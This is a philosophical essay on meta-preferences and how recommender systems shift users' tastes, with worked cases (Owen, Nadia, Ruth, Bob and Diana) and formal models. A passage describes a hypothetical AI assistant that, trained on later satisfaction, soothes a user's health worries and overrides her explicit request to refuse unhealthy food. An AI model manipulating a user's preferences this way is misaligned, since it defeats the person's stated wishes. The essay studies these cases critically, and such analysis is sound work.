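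People often have several first-order desires at once, and only some of them lead to action. Frankfurt calls the desire that moves someone to act that person's *will*. A *second-order volition* is a wish for a particular desire to be one's will. For example, at midnight Owen wants to watch another video and wants to sleep. If he wants to act on the desire for sleep, he has a second-order volition. When he keeps watching instead, his will is the desire for another video, which isn't the will he wants.

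Some second-order desires are not volitions. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to know what their craving is like. The doctor wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it, and might put it out of reach in case the craving comes. A teacher might similarly want to feel the pull of the short videos that her pupils can't put down, without wanting to spend her evenings on them. A feed that gave her the craving and then satisfied it would do more than she wanted.

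Frankfurt also compares three addicts, all with the same irresistible craving:

- The *unwilling addict* hates his addiction and tries everything to overcome it, but always fails. He wants the drug, he also wants to refrain, and he wants the second desire to win.
- The *wanton addict* may have the same two conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which of them wins.
- The *willing addict* is delighted with his condition. If the craving faded, he would try to bring it back.

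A *wanton*, in Frankfurt's sense, is anyone without second-order volitions. All animals and very young children are wantons, and adults act wantonly some of the time. A wanton can still be clever. A wanton addict may plan carefully how to get his drug, but he never considers whether he wants the craving to move him. A lot of scrolling is probably wanton too. Someone who watches forty clips on a train may have no opinion about whether she would like to want them. If so, she has no second-order attitude for a recommender to respect or violate.

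People can approve of a desire they couldn't get rid of, as Frankfurt's willing addict does. According to Frankfurt, the addict takes the drug freely, because he wants the desire that moves him, but his will isn't free, because the craving would have moved him whatever he thought of it. Frankfurt adds that if somebody else deliberately made him an addict, both of them may be fully responsible for his taking the drug. By analogy, a viewer delighted with her true-crime habit and a company that set out to create it could both be fully responsible for it.

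People can also have desires about their second-order desires, and so on without any theoretical limit. Frankfurt thinks a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to one desire, after which no further question arises. (Watson objects that a higher-order desire is just one more desire unless the person also identifies with it.)

The economist Amartya Sen made a related suggestion in 1977, which was to rank preferences themselves in order to understand conflicts among them. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021) applies this suggestion to revising a set of preferences when a new one conflicts with it. Suppose Nadia prefers crime to cooking and cooking to news, then discovers that she prefers news to crime. The three preferences form a circle, so if she keeps the new one, she must give up one of the old ones. If she cares more about keeping "cooking over news" than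 "crime over cooking", she gives up the second and ends up with cooking first, news second and crime last.

### Guilty pleasures and righteous hatreds

A person can like or dislike something, and can also like or dislike that fact about herself, so Ashton and Franklin distinguish four combinations. Here they are for one user of a video feed:

| | He likes the videos | He dislikes the videos |
|---|---|---|
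| **He likes that about himself** | *Righteous pleasure*: he loves films about birds and is glad that he does | *Righteous hatred*: he can't stand videos of street fights and is glad that he can't |
| **He dislikes that about himself** | *Guilty pleasure*: he loves celebrity feuds and wishes he didn't | *Guilty hatred*: he finds long political interviews unbearable and wishes he enjoyed them |

A recommender that learned only from what he watched would show him more birds and feuds, and would stop showing him street fights and interviews. It could not distinguish the top row from the bottom row.

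The attitudes in the four combinations need not be moral, even though their names sound moral. Frankfurt notes that people can form second-order volitions capriciously and for reasons unrelated to morality. This user's only reason for wishing he enjoyed political interviews may be that an attractive colleague talks about them. The table has no place for what Frankfurt calls a wanton, in this case a user who likes the feuds and has no opinion about liking them.

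Ashton and Franklin ask whether people who enjoy something as a guilty pleasure like different things from people who simply enjoy it. They don't answer the question, but if the two groups' tastes differ, even a platform that optimizes only for engagement would have a reason to distinguish them.

They also claim that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to eat healthily, whereas a chronic illness might change that wish. The claim is plausible, but the example compares a passing craving with a lasting ambition, so it doesn't show that a settled taste, such as Ruth's for jazz, is less stable than her opinion of that taste.

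### The tastes one would like to have later

One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them more, because he feels he is missing out on a whole cuisine. Ashton and Franklin call this a *conative preference*, meaning a preference about what one's preferences should be in the future. (Psychologists use "conative" more broadly, for any mental state that concerns how the world should be instead of how it is. Franklin and colleagues use the word that way, and their definition of meta-preferences covers present and future preferences alike.)

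Ashton and Franklin admit that the difference between a meta-preference and a conative preference seems slight. They separate the two because having a guilty pleasure doesn't imply wanting to lose it. A woman might be embarrassed by her love of a trashy soap opera and still want to love it next year, because it is the one thing she and her mother watch together. Conversely, a father may be glad that he enjoys his toddler's cartoons but hope that he won't still enjoy them in ten years.

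People sometimes want a new trait for a particular purpose. Ashton and Franklin mention an introverted professor who adopts extraversion because it makes him a better teacher. He could want to be extraverted when he lectures without wanting to become someone who enjoys parties.

A recommender can go against a conative preference by giving someone a taste she didn't want to acquire, or by keeping her from acquiring one she did want. A recipe app would do the second if it stopped showing mushroom dishes to the mushroom hater because he always skipped them. His preferences wouldn't change, so a test for preference shifts alone wouldn't detect the problem.

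### Opera, but not by hypnosis

Someone who wants to like opera may still refuse to be hypnotised into liking it. She has a conative preference for the result, but her *preference-change preference*, which concerns how her preferences change, is against the method. Franklin and colleagues argue that preference-change preferences matter separately because the ends do not always justify the means.

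She might accept other methods, such as a friend's enthusiasm, a course on Verdi, or a feed that plays her one aria a day after asking her. She might also welcome hypnosis to help her give up smoking. So a preference about preference change can depend on the taste being changed as well as the method, and a platform couldn't infer it from a general list of approved techniques.

Franklin and colleagues cite one objection to hidden methods from the philosopher Ben Colburn. If a subliminal technique gives a person a new preference, she can't correctly understand why she has it. On this view, people can acceptably change by learning or by deliberately working on their own character, but not through an addiction that someone else induces. Ruth may have a complaint of this kind. She is happy to love jazz, and might have agreed to a jazz record a day if the service had asked, but she misunderstood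 why the records kept coming.

### Goals, self-control and values

Long-term goals and self-control both resemble meta-preferences. A long-term goal, such as running a marathon, is usually about the world and need not involve any opinion about one's own desires. Self-control is the ability to put such a goal ahead of a short-term pleasure. For Franklin and colleagues, a meta-preference involves a further judgement about which of the two should take priority and how much of the other to give up for it. Owen's goal is to be asleep by midnight, and he shows self-control on the nights when he closes the app. His meta-preference might be that sleep should take priority, except when he is ten minutes from the end of a good film.

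A value is a view about what matters. Watson separates valuing from wanting because what a person most values may not be what moves her to act. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) proposes that AI systems represent values separately from tastes, fads and addictions. One approach it describes counts something as a value only if it is part of living well. This would include friendship but exclude getting rich, which people want for the sake of other things. A meta-preference can express a value, as when someone who cares about honesty wishes she didn't enjoy gossip. It can also reveal little about what a person values, as with the man who wants to impress his colleague.

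Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, arrange these notions in four layers: short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity and values. They place higher-order preferences about which motives should govern one's actions in the identity layer. A woman might want to stay in bed, plan to go running because it keeps her fit, think of herself as a runner, and value her health. The layers often conflict, as her wish to stay in bed does with her plan to run.

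Confusingly, they use "meta-preferences" for limits on what a system may do to a person. One limit concerns the conflict between her layers:

*D*₀ + γ*D*₁ + γ²*D*₂ + … ≤ ε

*D*ₜ measures how much the layers disagree at time *t*, γ is a number up to 1 that can give later disagreement less weight, and ε is the system's limit on the total. If γ is 1 and a viewer's layers disagree by 0.2 a day, the total after ten days is 2, which exceeds a limit of 1.5.

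This rule applies to the system, and a user could have no opinion about it. It also wouldn't protect a user with a guilty pleasure from the wrong remedy, because a feed could end her conflict by getting her to stop minding the pleasure. A second limit requires her to endorse the whole course of events by the preferences she has at the end, but by then she might endorse it. That seems a good reason to want the further limits, which include one on manipulation.

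### What a calm and informed person would want

An *idealised preference* is what someone would prefer under better conditions, typically with full information, careful reflection, enough time and no pressure. It can be about anything. If Owen, well rested on a Sunday afternoon, would choose to stop watching at eleven, that is an idealised preference about when to stop, even if he has never thought about his desires.

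Franklin and colleagues argue that idealised preferences, meaning what a user would choose if informed and calm, don't remove the need for meta-preferences, because the choice of those conditions relies on them. Favouring the calm Owen over the excited one means preferring some of his preferences to others. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are more emotional, and they wouldn't want a cooler version of themselves to have the final say on whom to marry. Franklin and colleagues also cite a 2009 study in which emotional decisions were sometimes more consistent than unemotional ones, so calm may not be the better condition even for someone who cares mainly about consistency.

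The argument shows that somebody has to choose the conditions, but it is less clear that the choice must come from the user's own meta-preferences. Edelman and colleagues, who include Franklin, see the same gap but draw a different conclusion. They argue that preferences can't determine what counts as full information or which circumstances distort a choice, so any appeal to idealised preferences or meta-preferences relies on outside judgements about human flourishing. They think it would be better to represent values openly from the start.

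Better information also leaves some cases undecided. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats informed preferences as a partial solution that works when people's preferences change because they learn more about what they want. If a well-informed person's preferences drift, or she chooses to change them, her new preferences are no better informed than her old ones. Similarly, more facts about jazz wouldn't settle Ruth's disagreement with her brother.

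Franklin and colleagues caution in a footnote that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order preference. A man might love wrestling videos but very mildly wish he preferred something his wife could stand. A feed that removed the wrestling would take away a great pleasure to satisfy a mild wish. Franklin and colleagues give no rule for weighing the two, and one may be hard to find because it isn't obvious how to compare the strength of a wish about a desire with the strength of the desire itself.

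### Being oneself on a feed

Brown uses Frankfurt's distinction to explain how recommenders affect *authenticity*, or being true to oneself, which Brown divides into two parts. *Volitional alignment* means acting on desires that one endorses on reflection. *Self-understanding* means knowing what those desires are, or knowing oneself well enough to form suitable ones. Brown's example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to turn up every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire, and she truly wants to paint. To live authentically, she would have to recognise this and then try painting.

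According to Brown, current recommenders work against volitional alignment by design, because they learn mainly from behaviour, which doesn't show whether people endorse what they do. In an example Brown quotes from the philosophers Nick Schuster and Seth Lazar, a person may be unable to resist headlines about what a 1990s star looks like today, but may also have a higher-order preference not to be drawn to them, because she cares about being productive, reading accurate news and spending less time on screens. The recommender records her clicks as evidence that she wants such headlines, but doesn't record her preference not to want them.

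"By design" may be slightly too strong. Value models such as the one Brown quotes subtract points for clickbait, which would help this reader. But a fixed penalty applies to every user, including those who are happy to read about 1990s stars.

Brown also cites a 2022 experiment in which people could set hard-to-override limits on their phone use. Without any reward, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks, and screen time in the experiment fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Brown likens such people to Frankfurt's unwilling addict. The result is good evidence that many people want to use their phones less than they do. It is weaker evidence about meta-preferences, since someone can set a limit and still be content with her taste for videos, just as a person who loves cake may buy only one slice.

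Feeds can also help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". Her behavioural data apparently reflected something about her preferences, even though such data reveal little about which preferences she wanted to have.

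The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to this use of algorithms, arguing that they generalise from groups of similar people, and that anyone who accepts their verdict about their own mind has stopped making up their mind for themselves. Brown replies that House answered a question the recommendations had raised, rather than simply accepting a verdict.

However, a feed can raise the question for a misleading reason. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills up with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she must behave like a conservative, and starts avoiding her relatives. But she may see those posts only because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with a large Muslim population. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain what "users like you" refers to, so that Farah could tell whether she was matched on her behaviour or her address.

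The two parts of authenticity can conflict. If House had told Spotify exactly what to play, she would probably never have asked for the sapphic playlist. Brown thinks well-designed controls can reduce this risk by showing users which groups they resemble, but doesn't claim that they would remove it.

### Nadia's answers

After six months on the video service, Nadia could hold all of these attitudes at once:

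| Attitude | What it concerns | Nadia's answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-order preference | Videos | She would rather watch crime than cooking |
| Meta-preference | The taste she has now | She wishes she weren't so entertained by real murders |
| Conative preference | The tastes she will have later | She wants to keep this one, because she and her sister watch together |
| Preference-change preference | How her tastes change | She would happily have caught it from her sister, but not from a feed built to keep her watching |
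| Long-term goal | Her life | She wants to open a bakery |
| Value | What matters | She thinks people should treat victims' families with compassion |
| Idealised preference | What she would choose if informed and calm | She would watch only series that the families had agreed to |

These answers are consistent because they answer different questions. The service's list of numbers for her, (0.3, 0.8), represents only the first answer. Her meta-preference is between that list and others she might have had, such as the (0.9, 0.2) she started with. Her conative preference is between the lists she might have next year, and her preference-change preference is between different ways of arriving at the same list.

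An engineer who knew only that a user considered crime content a guilty pleasure might remove it from her feed, and she would lose the evenings she spends on it with her sister. If the engineer knew only that she wanted to keep her taste for it, they might leave the feed unchanged, even though she objects to how she acquired that taste.

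## The argument that manipulation cannot be identified without meta-preferences

An engineer who guessed wrongly about Nadia's attitudes would serve her badly. It doesn't follow that the engineer needs to know them to find out whether the service manipulated her. Ashton and Franklin think it does need them. Their short paper doesn't set the argument out in steps, but it comes to this:

1. Some of the preference shifts that recommenders cause are welcome.
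2. Facts about what caused a shift don't separate the welcome shifts from the unwelcome or manipulative ones.
3. The user's meta-preferences do.
4. So any solution to preference manipulation has to take account of users' meta-preferences.

They write, "Causal analysis alone won't cut it." The argument is most plausible if "meta-preferences" also covers wishes about one's future tastes and how one's tastes change, so the term has that broad meaning below.

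The conclusion also assumes that a solution must allow the shifts users welcome. Otherwise, a service could avoid manipulating anyone by closing down, without learning anything about its users. Ashton and Franklin hold that preventing all shifts would be undesirable, because users often consent to them.

A bigger problem is that the phrase "unwelcome or manipulative" treats two distinctions as one. A change can be unwelcome without being manipulative, and people are sometimes glad of changes they were tricked into. Much of the argument depends on how closely the two are correlated.

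### Shifts that people are glad of

A few examples are enough to support the claim that some shifts are welcome. Brown imagines Hao, a bisexual man in his mid-forties who has been with his wife since his early twenties. His feed fills up with posts aimed at LGBTQ+ people. They make him want to explore his bisexuality, which had come to play little part in his life, and he seems glad to have this desire.

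A sceptic could reply that Hao learned something about himself and that his tastes stayed the same. Adomavicius and colleagues found in experiments that a displayed rating shifted how much viewers said they liked a programme, which the sceptic could explain by saying that the rating perhaps changed what they believed about it. But if recommenders never changed tastes, there would be much less manipulation to worry about. Ashton and Franklin also use "preference" loosely enough to include beliefs, so they would count Hao's case as a change of preference either way.

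They use the claim against earlier proposals, and it works better against the penalty that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 than against the method of Farquhar and colleagues. The penalty applies to any large departure from the baseline, including Ruth's love of jazz. Farquhar and colleagues' method only stops a system from changing preferences as a means to its reward, so someone could still come to love opera as a side effect of good recommendations.

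### One set of numbers, two stories

The main support for the claim about causes comes from a later paper, in which Carroll and colleagues gave Bob and Diana the same scores and rules for how their preferences change. Most people still find Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories alarming and Diana's workout fine.

Carroll and colleagues generalise from this example. Suppose it is right to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana, and that a system starts at random with one of them. Because the two sets of scores are identical, any rule that uses only the states, actions and scores must recommend the same behaviour in both cases, however it adds up the scores, so it will be wrong in one of them. Carroll and colleagues add that the verdict on Diana is open to dispute, since she may be entitled to be left alone on her couch.

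They also consider the reply that the model has left out whatever makes the two cases different. The missing information could in principle be added, but they think it would be very hard in practice to get people to report everything that matters morally, so software may well learn the same numbers for two situations that people judge in opposite ways.

This is a good argument against relying on a bare model, but a weaker one against relying on causes, because the model leaves most of them out. The model shows that an action moved Bob from one state to another, but not how. If the videos gave Bob false beliefs and the trainer gave Diana none, an investigator could tell the two cases apart without asking either of them anything.

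A fairer test keeps the process the same and varies only the person's attitude. Suppose twin sisters, Ines and Paula, watch the same honest, clearly labelled fashion videos for a year, and both acquire a taste for expensive clothes. Ines had wanted to care more about how she looks, while Paula had been trying to live on less, so the shift is welcome to Ines and unwelcome to Paula. Nothing about the feed explains this difference, so Ashton and Franklin seem to be right about the distinction between welcome and unwelcome shifts.

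### Lies that turn out well

The reverse test keeps the attitude the same and varies the process. Suppose two people are equally glad that they now love sailing films. One found the films through honest recommendations. The other started watching because the service showed her fake comments from her friends praising them. On a common view, this deception wronged her however much she now enjoys the films.

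Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, explains one thing that can be wrong with a cause in such cases. He calls an influence *covert* if it can explain what someone wants only if it is hidden. In an example he takes from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience wants ice cream at the interval. A viewer who learns about the frames can't sincerely go on wanting ice cream just because of them. She must either find another reason to want it or regard the desire as a craving she would rather not have.

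In Ruth's case, by contrast, the influence was hidden but probably not covert in Colburn's sense. Her service hid the low royalties on jazz, but she came to love jazz by listening to it for six months, and that could have worked just as well if she had known about the royalties. Susser and colleagues would still call the influence manipulative. On either account, an investigator could reach a verdict from facts about the service, without asking Ruth how she feels about loving jazz.

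Other writers also focus on what causes preferences to change. Kanwal and Tran would forbid a system to increase the factual errors in beliefs that shape a person's preferences, even if she is happy with those errors. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements change while an AI system is learning from them. It divides the changes into legitimate ones, which the system should follow, and illegitimate ones, which it might ignore, and argues that developers have to understand the mechanism behind a change to know which kind it is.

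Ashton and Franklin could reply that an objection to being deceived is itself a preference about how one's preferences change. For example, people who sign up for a mystery game agree to be lied to, and the lies don't wrong them. This seems right, but it shows only that agreeing beforehand can make a lie acceptable. Being pleased afterwards doesn't make it acceptable, since a person who forgives a lie has still been the victim of one. A regulator can know without surveying users that hardly any of them agreed to be shown invented comments attributed to their friends.

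### What a meta-preference can add

The example of Bob and Diana also provides the best case for consulting meta-preferences. Suppose Diana, tired and scrolling, doesn't want a nudge but wishes she wanted to exercise. The original Bob doesn't want conspiracy videos and has no wish to want them. They give the system's actions the same scores, but have opposite attitudes to having their preferences changed. Their meta-preferences therefore distinguish the two cases before either of them changes, which no later measurement can do.

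The system then has to use the information properly, and simply adding it to the score may not be enough. Over *H* steps, converting Bob earns the system 100*H* − 200 points and leaving him alone earns 10*H*, so converting him is ahead by

90*H* − 200

Suppose the original Bob can also give a single score to becoming a conspiracy theorist. To protect him, that score has to be lower than −700 with ten steps and lower than −8,800 with a hundred. No fixed score, however low, will protect him over a long enough horizon.

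This is a reason to treat a meta-preference as a limit on what the system may do, as Kanwal and Tran do with their list of constraints. But a limit applies however little the person cares about it, so even a mild wish could rule out a great pleasure, which Franklin and colleagues caution against.

### Changing the meta-preference instead

Ashton and Franklin admit that their proposal has a gap, because a recommender that had to respect users' meta-preferences could try to change those too. If it succeeded, its changes to users' ordinary preferences would count as legitimate. They don't know how easy this would be and suggest researching it.

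Carroll and colleagues describe a case that comes close. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The developers trained the assistant to maximise her later satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health achieves this better than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the original request.

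If asked at the end, Alice would say she approved of the change. It may also be easier for a platform to remove a user's guilt about a pleasure than to remove the pleasure. For example, Nadia wishes she weren't so entertained by real murders. A few well-chosen essays on why true crime is good for society might end that wish without reducing her viewing time.

One reply is that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, so that changing them takes more effort. That may make the problem smaller, but a system that plans over months has time to make the effort. Another reply is to limit how much a system may change a person, whatever she thinks of it. Kanwal and Tran do this by measuring the gap Δ(*t*) at each time *t* between her expected preferences under the system and under a baseline, and requiring

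Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*

Here *B* is a budget for influence. The description of a person includes her higher-order preferences, so the budget covers changes to those too. But the sum counts a lasting gap again at every step. If Ruth's love of jazz puts her 0.3 away from the baseline, that gap will use up a budget of 3 in ten weeks, even if the service never plays her another new record. The rule protects Alice, but it also treats Ruth's change as something to limit. It also needs a baseline, and has all the difficulties that come with one.

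### The fox and the grapes

People can also come to approve of a preference without anyone trying to influence them. In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes, decides that they are sour, and stops wanting them. The philosopher Jon Elster called this *adaptive preference formation*, in which a person unconsciously adjusts what she wants to what she can get.

A feed gives people many occasions to adapt their tastes to what they are shown. Suppose a streaming service almost never recommends the folk songs of the region where Mina grew up. After a year, she says that she has outgrown these sentimental songs and is glad of it. In Ashton and Franklin's terms, this is a righteous hatred, and a system that respects it will keep withholding the songs. But she may have come to dislike them only because the service rarely recommended them.

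Elster contrasted the fox with someone who engages in *character planning* by recognising the limits on her options and deliberately learning to enjoy what is available. In one place he wrote that drives shape adaptive preferences while meta-preferences shape planned ones, a distinction that fits Ashton and Franklin's argument well.

Colburn argues that this can't be right, using a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman grows up believing that she should obey her husband. She strongly wants not to wash the dishes, but she wants even more strongly not to have such disobedient desires, so she unconsciously suppresses the first desire. Her meta-preference shaped her desire, so by Elster's test this was character planning. Yet the meta-preference may itself be a case of sour grapes, a reaction to how little her society offers an independent-minded woman. Many people would say she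 would be freer if she listened to her dislike of washing up.

Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, distinguishes character planning from sour grapes by whether the person ends up with a coherent set of preferences. After sour grapes, Mina may still admire music that tells the story of a place and be unable to explain why these songs are an exception. Colburn thinks it is a mistake to look at the content of the preferences. On his account, sour grapes is a covert influence. The fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour if he tells himself that they seem sour because they are out of reach.

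### Why the higher desire should win

The philosopher Gary Watson asked why a desire should have authority over another desire just because it is about that desire. Some higher-order desires are trivial. Holton, in lecture notes on Frankfurt, mentions the philosopher Jeanette Kennett's example of someone who wants to want strawberries because wanting them would be socially useful. Other higher-order desires were acquired in a bad way. If a hypnotist implanted a second-order desire in someone, bringing her other desires into line with it would hardly make her free. We could require a third-order desire that approves of the second, but the hypnotist could have implanted that too, and so on at every level. Ashton and Franklin allow any number of levels, so their definition doesn't end the regress.

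The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) says that if someone has manipulated or oppressed a person, her reflective judgements about herself may be just as tainted as her everyday decisions. Reflection can also be a way of making excuses. A man who, after careful thought, excuses his six hours of daily scrolling as research has a meta-preference in favour of the scrolling.

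The best reply is probably to give up the idea that meta-preferences settle which shifts are manipulative, and to claim only that they can be useful. Paula's wish to live on less may come from her upbringing, and it may be no more truly hers than her taste for expensive clothes. But a platform can still learn from that wish that she won't welcome the change, which it can't learn from her clicks.

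### Viewers who have never thought about it

The viewer who watches forty clips on the train may not have any meta-preference about how her preferences change. If she doesn't, a rule that allows any change she doesn't object to would allow nearly all of them, while requiring her approval would forbid almost every change.

Asking the lawyer who wants to paint may not resolve this, because the question may create the preference she reports. Brown suggests that the lawyer may have become frustrated with her career only when a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself in that job. Kanwal and Tran go further and describe any attempt to find out people's preferences as an intervention in how those preferences form.

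Colburn's account of autonomy offers another option, on which a person endorses a value if she would judge it valuable when she thought about it. He imagines a woman gifted at both genetics and the piano who goes into cancer research without comparing the two careers. Her choice still expresses what she values, because she could have explained it if someone had asked. By the same standard, the woman on the train endorses her taste for the clips if she would approve of it on reflection.

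This works well when there is a definite answer she would give. Franklin and colleagues point out that people often resolve conflicts between their preferences differently depending on their circumstances, their company and how someone presents the issue. If she would approve on a Saturday with friends and disapprove on a Monday at her desk, it isn't clear that she has a meta-preference for the platform to find.

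### Changes nobody can judge beforehand

Some changes are too deep to assess in advance. Ashton and Franklin mention chronic illness, which can alter a person's meta-preferences as well as her preferences. They borrow the term *transformative experience* from the philosopher L. A. Paul. Having a child is a standard example, because a person can't fully know what it is like until she has one, and by then she may care about different things.

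The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks that she can still choose sensibly by finding out how parenthood turned out for people like her. Brown agrees but notes that this approach remains in dispute after the exchange between Paul and Pettigrew. If Pettigrew is right, recommenders should be unusually good at helping, because they have records of millions of similar people. If 90% of listeners like Ruth were glad, after six months, that they had come to love jazz, that would be decent evidence that she will be glad too.

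But the same method would also support converting Bob. Most people who have become conspiracy theorists are presumably glad that they saw through what they now consider lies. The figures measure how satisfied people are after a change has altered their standards, so they don't show whether someone with the original standards has reason to make the change.

Few feeds change people as much as parenthood does. Ruth could have tried jazz for a week and stopped if she hated it, but nobody can try parenthood before committing to it. The difficulty is more serious when the change is slow, because each week looks harmless and the person deciding whether to continue has changed a little each time.

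### Asking how the preference arose

Several of these problems concern where a meta-preference came from, so some philosophers have made history part of the test. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes a proposal by the philosopher John Christman, on which a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. she didn't resist its development when she attended to the process, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it;
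2. nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance;
3. her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Informally, a person's preference is her own if she wouldn't reject it on learning how it arose. This test handles the fox well, since he could hardly keep his opinion of the grapes if he saw what had produced it. If Mina learned that the service had dropped the songs because few other customers played them, she might not mind, or she might realise that she missed them. The test also applies to meta-preferences, so it gives a reason to discount the ones that a hypnotist implanted.

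The informal version and Christman's wording can give different results, because Christman's first condition applies to the process while it is going on, and the informal version applies to the finished preference, which someone can keep while condemning the way she got it. If Ruth had known about the royalties in January, she might have switched the jazz off in annoyance, and so resisted the development of her taste. When she learns about them in June, she may be cross with the service and still very glad that she didn't switch it off.

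The woman who wants to be obedient is a harder case, because she may know exactly how her upbringing formed her and approve of every part of it. To explain why her approval doesn't count, Christman would have to say that the upbringing itself inhibited her reflection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adding history may not avoid all the problems of relying on reflection. This case suggests why, since whether her approval counts depends on what was done to her, and her attitude can't reveal that.

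### Approval and fairness in four cases

Two questions have come up repeatedly: whether the person endorses the shift, and whether the process was fair. Suppose a process is fair if the service didn't deceive the person, conceal its reasons or exploit a weakness. All four combinations are possible:

| | Fair process | Unfair process |
|---|---|---|
| **The person endorses the shift** | A man who dislikes mushrooms asks a recipe app to help, and its weekly mushroom dish wins him over | Ruth comes to love jazz, which her service played because it was cheap |
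| **The person rejects the shift** | After a year of honest restaurant tips, Tom finds his mother's cooking bland and wishes he didn't | A betting app shows Leo invented stories about winners, and he acquires a taste for gambling that he hates |

The betting app manipulated its user, but the mushroom app did not. The other two cases test whether the user's approval or the fairness of the process matters more. Tom does not welcome his change, but it would be odd to say that the restaurant app manipulated him by telling him where the food was good. Ruth welcomes hers, yet many people would still say that her service manipulated her. If so, whether a change counts as manipulation depends on the process that produced it, and the user's disapproval is neither necessary nor sufficient.

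Ashton and Franklin could answer that fairness also depends on attitudes. If the recipe app had pushed mushrooms on a man who had asked it not to, the same dishes in the same order would have been an imposition. They describe manipulation as a deliberate change that an outside party makes without permission, which involves both the platform's intent and the user's attitude. Surveying users won't reveal whether the platform acted deliberately. Permission does depend on the user, though it isn't quite a preference. Ruth never agreed to a daily jazz record, but she might have if the service had asked.

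The argument seems to succeed in part. A platform needs to know its users' meta-preferences to tell which changes they would welcome, and often to tell which methods they would accept, but not to recognise a lie. "Solutions to preference manipulation" require this knowledge only if they must allow welcome changes as well as prevent wrongful ones. That seems a reasonable requirement for a recommender, but it goes beyond identifying manipulation.

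Users' attitudes toward a changed taste can also be evidence about the process that changed it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service has changed the tastes of 1,000 people, 200 of them unfairly. Of those it changed fairly, 90% endorse the result, compared with 60% of those it changed unfairly. Then 160 people reject their new taste, 80 of whom were changed unfairly, and 840 endorse it, 120 of whom were changed unfairly. A rejection therefore raises the probability of unfairness from 20% to 50%, while an endorsement lowers it only to about 14%.

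Suppose the system gets better at making people content, so that 90% of the second group also endorse the result. The probability is then 20% whether or not a person complains, so her attitude carries no information about the process. A regulator who relied on satisfaction surveys would see fewer complaints and might conclude that the service had improved.

### Which self to ask

The answer can also depend on when someone asks. Here are four of the earlier cases, with some guesses about how people would respond:

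| | Before the change | After the change | After learning how it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Objects | Approves | Might object, if he accepts that the videos were false |
| Diana | Objects to the nudge but wishes she wanted to exercise | Approves | Still approves |
| Alice | Objects | Approves | Might object that her assistant soothed her when she had asked for help |
| Ruth | Has no view | Approves | Still loves jazz but may resent the service |

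All four people approve of their change afterwards, so a test that asked only the later self would allow all four changes. Kanwal and Tran also ask the later self whether she endorses the change, and they acknowledge that her answer depends on how much later she is asked. Someone might endorse a change after six months and regret it after two years.

The earlier self has the advantage that this system hasn't influenced her yet, although other feeds may have. But she can be wrong, and giving her a permanent veto would prevent people from changing their minds. Alice might have good reasons to relax about food after a year, such as better health, and an assistant that still refused to order her a burger would be treating her like a child.

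One could instead consult a counterfactual self. A Ruth who had never used the service would be free of its influence, but she would know no more about jazz than Ruth did in January, and someone would have to work out what she was like. The actual Ruth with better information, shown in the right-hand column, is a more useful counterfactual. It is the only option that lets us look for a reason to distrust Bob's approval without also discarding Diana's.

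Perhaps a user's earlier and later selves should answer different questions. Only the earlier self can give permission, because permission has to come before the change. The later self is in the best position to complain, provided that someone tells her what happened. Neither self may be any help in Bob's case. If his conversion was thorough, he will dismiss the explanation as part of the conspiracy, and the case against the system will have to be based on the content of the videos.

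## Finding out users' meta-preferences and acting on them

Even when a user's opinion of a change is worth having, a platform has to find out what it is. Most nights, Owen wishes he had stopped watching sooner, but his video app records only that he kept watching. Engineers who wanted to respect his wish could try to infer it from his behaviour or ask him.

### Chips and salad

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host. A guest who empties a bowl of potato chips may want a refill, or may hope the host takes the bowl away. An empty salad bowl is better evidence that the guest wants more.

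In their model, the platform sincerely wants to make its users happy but sees only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. With probability *p*, a video appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the forward-looking self decides. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the *moreishness* of the videos. After each video there is also a probability *q*, the *span*, that the forward-looking self still wants more. If *v* is the average value of a video he wants, and *W* is what he would get from doing something else instead, then on average:

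net value of a visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

videos watched per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

In each formula, the first term covers the videos he wanted and the second covers those he watched because he couldn't stop. If the net value would be negative, he doesn't open the app.

Suppose that *v* is 3 and *W* is 1 for Owen, and that the app starts with videos that aren't moreish:

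| Videos on the app | *q* | *p* | Videos per visit | Net value to Owen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Longer-lasting interest | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.91 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly beyond that | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

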